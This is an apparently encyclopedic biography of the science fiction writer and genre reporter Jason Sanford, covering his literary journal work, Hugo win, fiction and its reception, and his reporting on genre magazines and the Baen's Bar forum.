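# Jason Sanford: Science Fiction Author and Genre News Reporter

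## From literary editor to genre reporter

Jason Sanford is an American writer of science fiction and fantasy who also reports on the people and companies that publish them. His fiction is mostly short stories, plus one novel, *Plague Birds* (2021), and four of these works have been finalists for the Nebula Award. His journalism appears mainly in a news column called Genre Grapevine, and in August 2026 he won the Hugo Award for Best Fan Writer. In the column's title, as in the field generally, "genre" means science fiction and fantasy, along with the writers, magazines, publishers, conventions and fans around them.

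The Nebulas and Hugos have different voters. Members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), a professional body, vote on the Nebulas, so a nomination is a judgement by other working writers. The Hugos belong to the World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, which volunteers run in a different city each year. Anyone can buy a membership and vote. A Nebula is dated by the year of the work it honours and presented the following year, while a Hugo is dated by the year of its ceremony. For the 2026 Hugos, members of that year's Worldcon, LAcon V, and the previous one cast 1,488 nominating ballots, according to LAcon V's *2026 Hugo, Lodestar, and Astounding Award Finalists* (2026). Only LAcon V members could then vote on the finalists.

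The name "fan writer" is slightly misleading. The category honours a person's writing about the genre in non-professional outlets, regardless of how they earn a living. Someone who sells stories to the leading magazines can still compete on the strength of essays published free online, as Sanford has done for years.

### storySouth and the case for online fiction

Sanford grew up in rural Alabama and studied anthropology and archaeology at Auburn University. He has worked as an archaeologist, and he volunteered with the US Peace Corps in Thailand, teaching English in a junior high school. Peace Corps Worldwide's *Jason Sanford and his storySouth Literary Journal* dates his service from 1994 to 1996. He then moved to Minneapolis and worked as an editor. According to SFWA's 2022 biographical note, *Jason Sanford*, he was then working in the media industry in the Midwest.

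In 2001 Sanford and the poet Jake Adam York founded storySouth, an online literary journal for new writing from the American South. York edited the poetry, and Sanford edited the fiction and nonfiction. The journal had nothing to do with science fiction, but it drew Sanford into a decade of arguing about the status of online writing. Hayden's Ferry Review (2008) recounted that he kept meeting people who took a story on the web less seriously than one in print. The established prizes reflected much the same view. Los Angeles Times' *Six more days to nominate short stories for the Million Writers Award* (2012) named the Pushcart and O. Henry prizes as two that often overlooked fiction on the web.

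Sanford responded by founding the Million Writers Award, for the best short story published online each year. Sources differ on when it began. The Los Angeles Times piece gives 2003, while *Two Things*, a post on the literary blog HTMLGiant, says Sanford has run it since 2004. In *Million Writers Award*, the novelist Laila Lalami passed on the call for nominations for the first contest, which covered fiction published online during 2003. The tenth, which Sanford opened to entries in *Million Writers Award update*, covered 2012. So the first award honoured stories from 2003 and took place in 2004.

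Readers could nominate one story, and editors could nominate several from their own magazines. Preliminary judges cut the nominations to a list of "notable stories", Sanford alone picked ten of these, and the public voted on them. The contest's name came from Sanford's argument about word of mouth. If a few hundred writers each told fifteen friends about one good story, and those friends each told fifteen more, he argued, the story would soon have more readers than a volume of *Best American Short Stories*. Three hundred writers would reach 4,500 people in the first step and 67,500 in the second if none of their friends overlapped, though in practice some do. In the first contest, anyone who nominated a story had to promise to email fifteen friends about the winner.

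The prize money came from donations and stayed small. HTMLGiant put the 2009 first prize at $100 when nominations opened. When the longlist of about 175 stories came out that April, the Los Angeles Times' *Million Writers Award* (2009) reported $500, "a respectable sum". The same article somewhat affectionately called the nominating process loose and shambolic. Stories had to run at least 1,000 words, but a couple of shorter ones made the list because they were good.

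That word limit annoyed some editors of online magazines, who thought very short fiction suited the web best. Sanford had already criticised the form in his essay "Who Wears Short Shorts? Micro Stories and MFA Disgust", which storySouth published in autumn 2004. The essay attacked the fashion for stories of about a hundred words and the Master of Fine Arts programmes in creative writing, which he accused of inbreeding. He argued that nobody can express a vision in 100 words, and that such stories also lose plot and character, leaving competent style and "a desire for lots of publication credits." Readers discussed the essay that November in *Short shorts* (2004), a thread on the large discussion site MetaFilter, where the replies began with a joke about blog entries and a correction to Sanford's history of the advertising jingle in the essay's title.

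A year later he took up a more serious quarrel, over accusations that the Alabama writer Brad Vice had plagiarised parts of a story collection. Sanford defended Vice in "The literary lynching of Brad Vice", published in storySouth on 4 November 2005, and York published an essay on the same side nine days later. Both were mentioned in the press coverage that followed, including a hostile article in the *New York Press* that called Vice "a charming plagiarist". The collection returned to print in 2007. Sanford wrote both of his own pieces as an advocate. They show that he was eager to argue in public about how publishing treats people, and willing to name names, but neither is reporting like his later work, which relies mainly on documents and interviews.

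By this time his interests were moving toward science fiction. In June 2007 the *New York Review of Science Fiction* ran his essay on what he called the literary establishment's "need-hate relationship" with speculative fiction. The British magazine *Interzone* was publishing his stories, and one reached the Nebula ballot for 2009. The Million Writers Award also shifted toward genre fiction, or at least the distinction between literary and genre fiction stopped mattering in its selections. The ten stories Sanford chose in 2009 came from literary journals such as *Agni* and *Narrative*, as well as the genre magazines *Strange Horizons* and *Orson Scott Card's InterGalactic Medicine Show*.

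In *New publisher and editors for storySouth*, Sanford (2008) announced on 16 December 2008 that he was giving up the journal because "the time has come to move on." Spring Garden Press in Greensboro, North Carolina, took over as publisher, with Terry Kennedy as editor. The new team's first issue appeared in March 2009, and Sanford (2009) praised it warmly in *storySouth's new issue and look*. He kept the Million Writers Award for some years afterward.

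### Genre Grapevine

Sanford kept writing criticism after he left storySouth, much of it for a monthly column in the Czech science fiction magazine *XB-1*, with English versions on his own website. In *Eligible for Hugo Award for Best Fan Writer*, a post listing his work from 2017, he counted more than 100,000 unique reads in one year for his essays on H. P. Lovecraft and racism. The news column was separate from these essays and began on Patreon, where readers pay a writer a small sum each month.

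In January 2018 Sanford was asking for Patreon backers mainly so that he could write more short fiction, and he planned to hire an e-book designer for his old stories once pledges reached $300 a month. The rewards included market reports, for instance on how many submissions the major magazines received and accepted, and a column called "Genre Gossip". The first instalment of Genre Grapevine appeared between January and August 2018. It looks like the same column with a new name, since Sanford promised news and submission information under both titles. He had already defended the word "gossip" in a 2010 essay called "On the Learning Tool That Is Genre Gossip".

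Sanford's reasons for the column were practical. In *Genre Grapevine columns on Patreon*, he wrote that as a beginner he would send a story to a magazine and learn months later that it was closing, or send a manuscript to a publisher that turned out to have a two-year backlog. Insiders discussed these things at conventions and on private forums, but for a newcomer the information was "so scattered or hard to find as to be unknowable." He intended the column to make it available to everyone.

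Sanford (2018), in *My weekly Genre Grapevine columns on Patreon*, was still offering the weekly column for a dollar a month in November, but he released the bigger investigations free. When File 770's *Pixel Scroll 4/15/18* (2018), a daily round-up on a long-running fan news site, linked to his April report on sales of the *Writers of the Future* anthologies, the excerpt included his note that the analysis was free to the public and that readers who liked it might back the Patreon. This suited him well, since the reports that did the most to attract subscribers were also open to Hugo voters. Sanford's post the following year, also titled *Eligible for Hugo Award for Best Fan Writer*, argued that his sample pieces qualified for the category because he had released them free.

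Genre Grapevine later also appeared on Substack. Reletter's *Genre Grapevine*, a newsletter directory entry, describes that edition as "freemium", with some content free and some for paying subscribers. By 2024 the regular column, once weekly, had become a monthly digest, and illness and other troubles led Sanford to publish catch-up issues covering two months that year.

Sanford's special reports each cover a single subject, while a digest collects many news items from its period and comes out on a schedule. He publishes a special report when he thinks it is ready or cannot wait. In October 2024, he published a report on allegations against a writer before the column due on the 31st, explaining that it was important enough to go first.

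An example from earlier in 2024 is "What the Hell Is Going On With SFWA?", which covered the recent staff turnover at the writers' association as it approached its sixtieth anniversary. Sanford's newsletter profile lists membership of both SFWA and the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), so he was reporting on an organisation he belongs to and whose members had voted his fiction onto their ballots. This overlap is probably unavoidable in a field this small, and he discloses it. Readers should still keep it in mind, because a member has a stake in how the story turns out, even if he also hears things that an outside reporter would not.

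### The Best Fan Writer award

The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Jason Sanford* lists him as a finalist for Best Fan Writer every year from 2021 to 2025 and as the winner in 2026. Some older biographies give lower counts. The SFWA note calls him a two-time finalist, which was correct in 2022. Winners in the years he lost include Chris M. Barkley in 2023 and, according to Seattle Worldcon 2025's *2025 Hugo Voting Statistics* (2025), Abigail Nussbaum in 2025. Sanford and Barkley later wrote an investigation of the 2023 Hugos together.

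Sanford won at the LAcon V ceremony, which The Hugo Awards' *2026 Hugo Awards Results* (2026) dates to 30 August 2026. He had placed fourth in the nominating round, where LAcon V's *2026 Hugo, Lodestar and Astounding Awards* (2026) lists him on 31 of the category's 308 ballots, behind Roseanna Pendlebury (54), Alex Brown (44) and Örjan Westin (33).

The final vote uses a ranked ballot. Voters put the finalists in order, the count eliminates whoever is last, and each of the eliminated finalist's ballots passes to the next surviving name on it. "No Award" stands as an option alongside the six people. The rounds went like this:

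| Round | James Davis Nicoll | Jason Sanford | Roseanna Pendlebury | Örjan Westin | Alex Brown | Jay Brantner | No Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 129 | 123 | 108 | 106 | 76 | 46 | 28 |
| Second | 129 | 123 | 108 | 106 | 77 | 48 | |
| Third | 135 | 127 | 111 | 114 | 85 | | |
| Fourth | 143 | 156 | 129 | 120 | | | |
| Fifth | 160 | 187 | 164 | | | | |
| Sixth | | 246 | 192 | | | | |

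Nicoll led for three rounds but lost the lead when Brown was eliminated, because 29 of Brown's 85 ballots went to Sanford and only eight to Nicoll. When Nicoll was eliminated, Sanford gained 59 votes and Pendlebury 28. Sanford was the first choice of one voter in five, and he won with the support of people who had preferred someone else. Voters also preferred him to no award at all by 354 to 41, in a separate check on the winner. Of the 2,492 people who cast a final Hugo ballot, 616 voted in this category, fewer than in any other except long-form editing.

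In *I won a Hugo Award! Plus my Best Fan Writer speech*, Sanford (2026) explains that he had stayed at home, fallen asleep with a bad cold before the ceremony began, and learned that he had won when he woke in the middle of the night. Barkley accepted the award for him and read his speech.

The speech is mostly about autism. Sanford describes growing up on the autistic spectrum in rural Alabama, isolated and unable to understand why he did not fit in. Teachers and other adults told him something was wrong with him. Science fiction and fantasy stories helped him make sense of the world and persuaded him that the adults were mistaken. He says the genre saved his life, and he writes about it because he wants it to be "welcoming to everyone who needs it", as he needed it then. This reason is more personal than the one he gave in 2018, when he was complaining about closed magazines and slow publishers,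 but in both cases he is thinking of people who are shut out.

In the speech, he also accused the US president and secretary of health of stigmatising autistic people, and said he refused to stay silent about it. It closes with a passage from his essay "When They Say They've Cured Autism", whose last line is "We are as normal as life itself."

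## The fiction and how it was received

Sanford has published dozens of stories since 2007. Many of his protagonists, including miners, musicians, a princess and at least one monster, live under rules made by someone more powerful, and trouble starts when they question those rules. Readers have judged his fiction in magazine polls, other writers on the Nebula ballot, and reviewers in print. They don't entirely agree, partly because votes and reviews measure different things.

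### *Interzone* and its readers

Sanford found his first large readership in Britain, which amused him as an American. He told Carl Slaughter in a 2016 interview for File 770 that the editor Jetse de Vries had picked his first *Interzone* story out of the slush pile of unsolicited manuscripts. The magazine later published more than a dozen of his stories.

Sanford came first three years in a row in *Interzone*'s annual poll, in which readers voted on the previous year's stories. The Science Fiction Awards Database lists the winners as "When Thorns Are the Tips of Trees" (2008), "Sublimation Angels" (2009) and "Plague Birds" (2010), which tied for first. Six more of his stories from 2008 to 2013 finished between second and seventh. "Mirrorblink" came second and "Paprika" third, although Sanford calls both runners-up in *Short Fiction*, his own list of publications.

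Nine placings in six years are good evidence of a loyal readership but weaker evidence of anything else, because the voters already read *Interzone* and were comparing Sanford only with its other contributors. When Slaughter asked why his work connected with *Interzone* readers more than with others, Sanford rejected the premise and said they had seen it first.

"Sublimation Angels", the 2009 winner, is set on an alien planet so cold that the atmosphere has frozen, and the human settlers must mine the air as ice to breathe. The main character, Chicka, is a young man whose identical twin was killed for questioning their place in the universe. Their society is rigid, and its rigidity is easy to defend when a day without digging means suffocation. Chicka wants to know whether that defence is true and why his brother had to die for asking. A reviewer at SF Signal described the story as being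 about "freedom, rebellion, and seeking the truth". Sanford's page for the e-book, *Sublimation Angels*, quotes that review and four others, all favourable.

The novella was a Nebula finalist for 2009. SFWA defines a novella as a work of at least 17,500 but fewer than 40,000 words. Nebula voters had no particular tie to *Interzone*, so the nomination was evidence that Sanford's work appealed beyond the magazine's readers, which another poll win would not have been.

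The magazine then gave him most of issue 231, for November and December 2010, which carried three new stories and a long interview. Anthony G. Williams reviewed them all in *Interzone 231*. In "Peacemaker, Peacemaker, Little Bo Peep", American mobs trill "Peace!" while they slaughter anyone who uses violence, including police officers, and a policewoman escapes with a serial killer's help. In "Memoria", spacecraft cross between parallel worlds, but ghosts possess some of the crew. Convicts can leave jail by volunteering as "shields" who take the ghosts in, and they gradually lose their own memories and minds. In "Millisent Ka Plays in Realtime", people pay for schooling, medicine and shopping with periods of service to a lord, and the debt is recorded in their genes. A young musician discovers that the system can fail.

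Williams thought the ideas were original and the writing was of a high standard. He also warned that the plots were complex and some passages needed a second reading, which "might absorb some readers and irritate others". Reviewers have made similar remarks about Sanford ever since.

### SciFi Strange

In the *Interzone* interview, Sanford argued that a new form of science fiction was developing, which he called SciFi Strange. The name came from a compliment by David Hartwell and Kathryn Cramer, who edited an annual anthology of the best science fiction. They had described one of his stories as "new weird SF", after the New Weird, a fantasy movement that includes China Miéville and Jeff VanderMeer. Sanford liked both writers and began to wonder whether science fiction had a similar trend.

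Sanford defines a SciFi Strange story as one that has well-crafted language and a strong sense of wonder, and that takes a multicultural world and diverse sexuality for granted. It pushes at the edge of what is scientifically possible and often looks like fantasy, but it remains science fiction. He described it as writing for a time when the frontiers of science are "almost philosophical in nature".

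About half of this definition describes a story's quality rather than its kind. If SciFi Strange requires high literary standards, nobody can write a bad example of it, and the term starts to function as a list of recommendations. Sanford did produce such a list. Gizmodo's *Science fiction is getting seriously strange* reproduced his "dream anthology", which ranged from Ted Chiang and Nnedi Okorafor to an older William Gibson story and included Sanford's own "The Ships Like Clouds, Risen by Their Rain". He told objectors to "kiss off". He was more modest with Slaughter, calling it "totally pretentious" to name a subgenre by oneself and leaving others to decide whether SciFi Strange existed.

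The useful part of the definition is its claim about science fiction that looks like fantasy. Sanford's own test case was "Blood Grains Speak Through Memories", a novelette published in the magazine *Beneath Ceaseless Skies* in March 2016. On its far-future Earth, microscopic machines called grains run through the whole ecology and defend it from human damage. They bond with certain people, called anchors, who each sense and act on the needs of one stretch of land. The grains won't let anyone else settle. Frere-Jones Roeder is an anchor who has come to see this as tyranny, partly because the bond can make her do horrific things. Her late husband had a plan to rid the world of the grains. When a nomad girl becomes infected with them, Frere-Jones can no longer put off deciding where she stands.

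This is difficult for her because the grains work. Happiness Is Free SF's *Blood Grains Speak Through Memories* (2017), a blog post from a reader's tour of that year's Nebula finalists, says they protect the world but "commit a fair amount of evil in the process". Destroying them would free the nomads but also remove whatever has kept people from ruining the planet again.

The story only half fits the label SciFi Strange. Its fairies turn out to be technology, and its heroine is tied to her land like someone in a folk tale, so it produces the effect Sanford described. But he also insisted that SciFi Strange is not fantasy, which is harder to maintain here. The novelette came out in a special issue devoted to science fantasy, an older name for much the same mixture, and the blogger placed it "on the border between fantasy and technology". The label is a fair description of how Sanford's stories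 feel to read, but this kind of fiction seems to have had a name already.

Critics liked the story a great deal. Sanford collected their comments in *My novelette "Blood Grains Speak Through Memories" in Beneath Ceaseless Skies*. Rich Horton, writing in *Locus*, the field's trade magazine, called it "cool and strange stuff, almost gothic at times, thought-provoking and honest". Eric Kimminau of Tangent Online, which reviews short fiction, gave it "my highest possible recommendation". Authors naturally quote their warmest reviews, so Horton's later decision to reprint the story in his annual anthology is better evidence than the quotations. Ordinary readers were a little cooler, and *Blood Grains Speak Through Memories* averages 3.82 from 57 ratings on the book site Margins.

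The novelette was a Nebula finalist for 2016, and Sanford wrote more stories set in its world. His *Blood Grains sequence of stories* describes four linked works, each with a different main character, that together form a "mosaic novel" of just under 80,000 words. The last appeared in 2022.

### "The Eight-Thousanders"

Sanford's next Nebula finalist, for 2020, was *The Eight-Thousanders*, a vampire story set on Mount Everest that has little to do with SciFi Strange. The title is climbers' term for the fourteen mountains higher than 8,000 metres, where the air at the summit has too little oxygen to keep a person alive for long. *Asimov's Science Fiction* published the story first, and *Apex Magazine*'s 2021 reprint is free to read.

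Keller, the narrator, works for Ronnie Chait, a venture capitalist who is climbing without bottled oxygen and who gives popular talks about how nobody on Everest can rely on anyone else. Near the top they find a man freezing to death. Keller, whose little brother died alone in a hospital, doesn't want to leave the man, but Ronnie climbs on and Keller follows. Ferri, a woman in a faded red parka, offers to stay instead. She is several centuries old and comes from Italy. So many people die on Everest that she can feed there without having to kill.

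A storm catches Keller and Ronnie on the way down. Ronnie, whose mind is failing for lack of oxygen, throws Keller's only full bottle off the mountain, and Ferri gives Keller a spare. After two nights in the tents, the lead guide, Nyima, ropes the two men together. Nyima lets Ronnie believe that Ronnie is helping Keller, because Ronnie would never accept help. Keller realizes that if he saves his boss, Ronnie will hate him for it and find a way to hurt him. Keller cuts the rope, and Ferri sits down beside Ronnie to wait.

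Keller survives but will lose his nose and half of his fingers and toes to frostbite. Nyima, who knows what happened, gives him a story to tell: "You tried to save him." Ferri visits the medical tent in Ronnie's coat and predicts that Keller will be back. He decides that she's right, and that she will be there when the mountain eventually kills him, so he won't die alone as his brother did.

Ronnie dies because of his own philosophy, which is satisfying but not very surprising. The comparison between Keller and the vampire, Ferri, is a better idea. Ferri says she feels nothing and avoids killing only because she once decided to. Keller has always counted on his feelings to make him a better man than Ronnie. At that altitude the feelings stop, and he has no rule of his own to replace them. Sanford even has Ferri mock the dead brother as a motive ("Too predictable") just when a reader might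 be thinking the same.

In *Q&A with Jason Sanford* (2020), on the *Asimov's* blog, Sanford called Everest "a microcosm of our world's problems", including wealth, racism, class and toxic masculinity. He was writing a series of stories about masculinity at the time. "The Eight-Thousanders" is less didactic than these comments suggest. Its character Ferri first appeared in "May Our Voices Sing Like Blood from Open Wounds", set during the Italian Renaissance. "The Eight-Thousanders" won Sanford an Ohio Arts Council award before any magazine had printed it, and Ellen Datlow later chose it for her annual best horror anthology.

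### *Plague Birds*

The novel grew out of the story that had tied for first place in the *Interzone* poll. Sanford said in Darian Bianco's *Interview Series with Jason Sanford! Part One*, on his publisher's website, that the 2010 story is roughly the first part of the book. He returned to the setting in 2011 with "The Ever-Dreaming Verdict of Plagues", but the novel took another ten years. He traced the idea to stone hand axes, which humans made for about two million years and whose use slowly changed them. He wondered how artificial intelligence and genetic engineering might similarly change people.

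*Plague Birds* takes place thousands of years after civilisation collapsed, in part through conflict between genetically modified humans. Their descendants still carry animal genes and are too dangerous to live together in large numbers, so they live in small, scattered settlements. An AI watches over each settlement and is gradually removing the modifications from its people. These AIs are mostly kind, and the young people in the heroine's village play a kissing game with their AI, Blue. The AIs can also control what people perceive, so that someone can trip over a stranger and not notice.

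The plague birds deal with serious crimes. Each is a human with a second, far more violent AI in their blood, and together they travel between settlements as judge and executioner. Red lines glow on their faces, and everyone hates them. Eighteen-year-old Crista has more reason than most, because as a child she watched one kill her mother. Then attackers fatally wound a plague bird named Derena near Crista's village. To save the village and her father, Crista agrees to take over Derena's AI, Red Day.

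The two of them set off after the killers, a group called the Veil whose leader, Ashdyd, has near-magical powers. They chase the group through a forest whose trees attack the mind and a monastery that stores all human knowledge, and on to Seed, a living city that Crista's mother used to describe. Companions join them on the way, including Diver, a being more than 20,000 years old who looks and behaves like an obnoxious girl.

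Sanford divides the power to punish between Red Day, who has the force and is ready to use it, and Crista, who supplies the body and most of the reluctance. Neither is fully in charge, and they argue about it for much of the book. A condemned person has some protection because a human with a conscience is present at the killing, but this depends entirely on who that human is, and Crista's mother was not protected. The gentler AIs in the villages raise a similar problem, because people who can't trust their own senses can't check whether their guardians deserve trust.

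The novel ultimately rejects the plague birds as an institution. According to Fantastic Fiction's listing for the sequel, *Plagues of Dissension*, Crista betrays her fellow plague birds to save Seed, and people and AIs then move there to escape the threat of execution. She stays with Red Day, though, and Sanford told Bianco that the two are still bickering ten years later.

Reviewers agreed that *Plague Birds* was crowded but disagreed about whether that was a fault. Publishers Weekly's 2021 review called the novel "head-scratchingly loopy" and complained that its ingenious complications sometimes squeezed the life out of the story. It recommended the book to anyone who liked the thought of *The Wizard of Oz* retold by A. E. van Vogt, a mid-century writer famous for dreamlike plots. In *Plague Birds by Jason Sanford*, Alice Violett, a British blogger who received a free copy from the publisher,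 found the novel easy to follow because Sanford gives information only as the reader needs it, and enjoyed the jokes.

Brandon Crilly's opinion fell between theirs. In his review, Black Gate's *In 500 Words or Less* (2021), he found the novel driven more by ideas than by character and thought the sniping between Crista and Red Day was the most human thing in it. He compared them to Eddie Brock and Venom, the comic-book journalist and the alien that shares his body. Before the novel begins, a neighbour and former lover physically assaulted Crista. Crilly, unlike the other two, raised Sanford's use of this for motivation and plot, but he couldn't decide how he felt about it and said he wasn't in a position to judge it properly.

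The warmest praise is on Sanford's website, where the page for his novel *Plague Birds* quotes Monica Grau Seto of the Spanish paper *Nueva Tribuna*. She ranked it among the best science fiction novels of recent years and read it as a fierce critique of humanity for playing at being gods. The page also has endorsements from fellow writers, including Mercurio D. Rivera, who called the novel "a masterpiece in world-building" and whose work Sanford had earlier picked for his SciFi Strange anthology. Endorsements between colleagues aren't improper, but they are mainly evidence that a writer has friends in the field.

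The award nominations carry more weight. *Here Are the 2021 Nebula Award Finalists!* (Armstrong, 2022) listed *Plague Birds* with four other novels, by C. L. Clark, P. Djèlí Clark, S. B. Divya and Arkady Martine. Imprints of large publishers had released those four, while Apex is a small press. Sanford had also feared that the book would go unnoticed because the pandemic had stopped authors from promoting their work in bookshops, so the nomination was a real achievement. It may not have reflected the novel's merits alone, since many SFWA members by then also knew Sanford from Genre Grapevine, and the votes can't show how much that influenced them.

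For that reason, the Philip K. Dick Award is a useful second opinion. It goes to science fiction first published in the United States as a paperback, and a jury chooses the finalists. Apex Book Company's *Plague Birds by Jason Sanford is a Philip K. Dick Award finalist* names the five judges, including the chair, Molly Tanzer. A panel of five can have its own quirks, but a large following among voters doesn't help an author become a finalist.

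With the Nebula nomination, Sanford has been a finalist once in each of the award's four length categories, but he has not won. Apex published the novel on 21 September 2021, though some sources date it to 2022, the year of both award ceremonies.

Apex reissued *Plague Birds* in June 2026 as *Plague Birds: The Red Day Edition*. According to Apex Book Company's *Preorders Are Live for PLAGUE BIRDS*, the edition has newly edited text, an afterword and an added story, "Little Fathers of Darkness", which first appeared in a 2023 anthology. The publisher scheduled the sequel, *Plagues of Dissension*, for October 2026.

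### *We Who Hunt Alexanders*

Between the two editions Sanford published a horror novella, *We Who Hunt Alexanders* (2025), also with Apex. Its narrator, Amelia, is a ripper, one of a hidden race of monsters who eat violent men, whom they call Alexanders. Other rippers feel only anger, but Amelia has the full range of emotions, and her ailing mother, Danjay, thinks this makes her weak. After religious zealots drive them from their home, they settle in Medea, a vaguely Victorian city, where Amelia has to learn to hunt before her mother dies. She befriends Abner, a human boy who can see her when other people can't and who shares her taste for penny dreadfuls.

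In *Books*, Sanford calls Amelia a "neurodivergent monster", and the book is close in spirit to his Hugo speech about growing up autistic among adults who thought something was wrong with him. Amelia, too, finds that the difference her mother worries about is a strength. The book also has a good legal puzzle. The most dangerous man in Medea is a church demonfinder who stirs up violence but never commits any. By the rippers' rules he isn't an Alexander, so they can't act against him.

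Publishers Weekly's review of *We Who Hunt Alexanders* (2025) was harsher than its review of the novel. It praised the characters and the anatomy of the rippers but called the novella "flimsy", with an incomplete plot and ambitious ideas that had too little time to develop. "Readers will be frustrated," it concluded. But Violett, in *We Who Hunt Alexanders by Jason Sanford*, thought Sanford had fitted a whole world into the short form and found the book "unexpectedly heartwarming". Some reader reviews on Goodreads were also warm. One reader there, who had an advance copy from Apex and Sanford, especially liked that the rippers make each man feel the harm he has done while they eat him.

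## Reporting from interviews, forum posts and leaked emails

Some of the magazines that bought Sanford's fiction also appear in his journalism, but the reliability of each report depends less on these ties than on his source material.

### What the magazines live on

In August 2019, Sanford congratulated *Beneath Ceaseless Skies*, which had published his story "Blood Grains Speak Through Memories", on reaching a fundraising goal. In the same Twitter thread, he argued that science fiction and fantasy magazines were doing better than ever. Several editors and publishers told him he was wrong. Sanford begins *#SFF2020*, his free report on the state of genre magazines, by admitting the mistake and then tries to explain it.

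Four well-known magazines had closed within two years, even though SFWA listed more than 25 professional-level magazines, probably more than had ever existed at once, and most magazines had gained readers in 2018. Sanford interviewed staff at nine that were still publishing: *Amazing Stories*, *Asimov's*, *Beneath Ceaseless Skies*, *Clarkesworld*, *Escape Pod*, *Fireside*, *FIYAH*, *Strange Horizons* and *Uncanny*. He published the interviews with his report, so readers can check what he took from them.

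Sanford took his circulation figures from *Locus*, whose latest survey covered 2018. *Asimov's*, which charges for its stories, had 17,697 paid subscriptions, though the print and digital figures he gives add up to 17,687. *Clarkesworld*, which puts its stories online free, had 3,800 digital subscribers, but 42,000 people visited its website each month and 14,000 listened to its podcast. *Clarkesworld* may well have reached more people, although *Asimov's* had more than four times as many paying subscribers. Sanford is careful to say only that the free magazine "may potentially" have more readers. A website visitor might be a writer looking up the submission rules, and some of the podcast listeners probably visit the site too.

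In an interview, Scott H. Andrews, the editor and publisher of *Beneath Ceaseless Skies*, estimated that he had worked about 30 hours a week unpaid for the magazine's entire eleven years. He said that paying the whole staff $15 an hour would cost another $45,000 a year, double what the magazine spent on stories. At that rate, $45,000 would cover 3,000 hours of work a year, roughly half of it his own.

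Other magazines had similar arrangements. Lynne M. Thomas and Michael Damian Thomas, who together worked about 80 hours a week on *Uncanny*, paid their staff but not themselves. *Escape Pod* had nearly eliminated unpaid work, which made up only 15 minutes of the five or six hours that each story took. Vanessa Rose Phin of *Strange Horizons* pointed out that unpaid editing favours people who can afford to do it, which affects who gets to choose the stories.

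Sanford's interviews can't settle whether free fiction caused the magazines' financial trouble, because he asked editors, not readers, why readers don't pay. Neil Clarke of *Clarkesworld* thought so many free stories had "devalued short fiction", and many other editors agreed. The Thomases thought magazines were caught in the same market forces as newspapers. Charging for stories isn't enough by itself, which complicates Clarke's argument. By Sanford's figures, *FIYAH* kept its stories for paying customers and had only 325 subscriptions.

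He also relied on the editors' own figures. To refute the old joke that more people submit to genre magazines than read them, he quoted the Thomases' statement that *Uncanny*'s monthly submitters came to ".05%" of its monthly readers. With 28,000 visitors a month, that would be 14 people. They presumably meant 5%, or 1,400 people, which still refutes the joke, but Sanford printed the figure uncorrected.

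A more serious limitation is that the nine included none of the four closed magazines. Sanford had named *Apex Magazine* as one of the four, and its publisher, Jason Sizemore, wrote to him afterwards that it was profitable and growing when it closed, and that he had closed it because he needed a break. Sanford added this to the report, which was useful because readers would naturally have taken the closure as a sign of financial trouble. Less than two years later, Sizemore's company published Sanford's novel *Plague Birds*.

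### Baen's Bar

Unlike the magazine editors, who had agreed to talk to Sanford, the people in his next big investigation didn't know he was writing about them. Baen Books publishes a lot of military science fiction and has many conservative readers, though its authors vary widely in their politics. For more than twenty years it had run a forum called Baen's Bar, which required an account. On 15 February 2021, less than six weeks after a mob attacked the US Capitol, Sanford published a free report on Patreon arguing that people were using the forum "to advocate for extremist political violence", as Amazing Stories' *Jason Sanford Identifies Political Violence on Baen's Forum* recorded at the time.

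He quoted users' posts as evidence, under their usernames. Someone called Theoryman wrote that making a large city uninhabitable was "quite easy" and that "the Left lives in cities." *The Attempted Deplatforming You Probably Never Heard Of*, a hostile article on the conservative legal blog Legal Insurrection, reprinted several other passages. A user called Turk, who had joined on 11 January, wrote that the police officer who led rioters away from the Senate floor should have let them in. APPilot complained about "the lack of immediacy on the right" and asked whether people were going to sit and watch as they had in the late 1930s. In other threads, users discussed how to equip a militia.

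Some of the quotations were unpleasant but did not call for violence. Captrandy, for example, thought white men could solve the country's political conflicts by staying home from work for a month. Including posts like this made the forum look worse but weakened the case about violence.

Sanford also discussed people who were not anonymous, including Tom Kratman, a Baen novelist with his own section of the forum. A month before Sanford wrote about it, File 770's *Pixel Scroll 1/9/21 Magnetic Monopology* (2021) quoted a post there in which Kratman advised Donald Trump to found a political party with a "well-armed militia". People in the field could therefore have known about some of this before Sanford's report.

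Baen's publisher, Toni Weisskopf, closed the whole forum from noon on 16 February. File 770's *Weisskopf Announces Hiatus for Baen's Bar* reproduced her notice, which described the closure as a break while the company looked into speech that "may have become unlawful". The Baen author Larry Correia said instead that people had complained to the company's internet providers, and that she had acted to stop the providers from cutting Baen off. In a longer statement, Weisskopf wrote that the moderators were volunteers, no user had complained, and Baen would not censor lawful speech. Sanford replied that Baen already moderated the forum when it wanted to, for example through a list of banned topics.

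The most substantial objection came from Eric Flint, a socialist and former union activist who had published 67 novels with Baen. He called the report a "hit piece" built on selective anecdotes from people nobody had heard of. Sanford had written of "tons of discussions" about a second civil war and a "large number of posts" urging violence. Flint asked whether that meant a few posts each by many people or many posts by a few. He thought it was a handful of blowhards in the Politics section, which he had stopped reading about 23 years earlier. He also objected that Sanford had made Baen look like a right-wing publisher by giving its other authors only a sentence or two.

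Cat Rambo, a former SFWA president who had moderated that organisation's forums, replied that Theoryman was one of the Bar's moderators and so could hardly be dismissed as a stranger. Rambo later added that Theoryman had held that role for only two months. Rambo, who has had stories in Baen anthologies, also pointed out that the report was about the forum, and a company that publishes socialists can still host people who discuss killing their opponents.

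Flint was right about the counting, because without totals readers can't tell from the report how common such posts were. One File 770 reader looked around the forum for about an hour shortly before the closure, found the objectionable material only in Politics, and saw nothing resembling actual planning. But Sanford's central claim was that people were using the forum to advocate violence, and a few clear examples are enough to support that. Those examples can't show what the typical user thought or whether anyone meant to act.

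The journalist Andrew Liptak, in *Transfer Orbit Roundup*, accepted Sanford's conclusions but criticised his method. Sanford hadn't asked Baen for comment, and apparently hadn't questioned any forum users either. This led to at least one error. Relying on the forum's list of banned topics, Sanford wrote that the novelist Mercedes Lackey had left after a rant about Baen and its founder. File 770's *Pixel Scroll 2/21/21 He Was Born With A Gift For Pixels* (2021) carried his correction. Lackey told him she had left after objecting to users who, after the September 11 attacks, talked about murdering all Muslims.

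Flint alleged a similar mistake. Sanford had cited an Indian user's nickname, "The Swarthy Menace", as an example of the forum's racism. According to Flint, the man had helped Kratman invent the name and was furious with Sanford.

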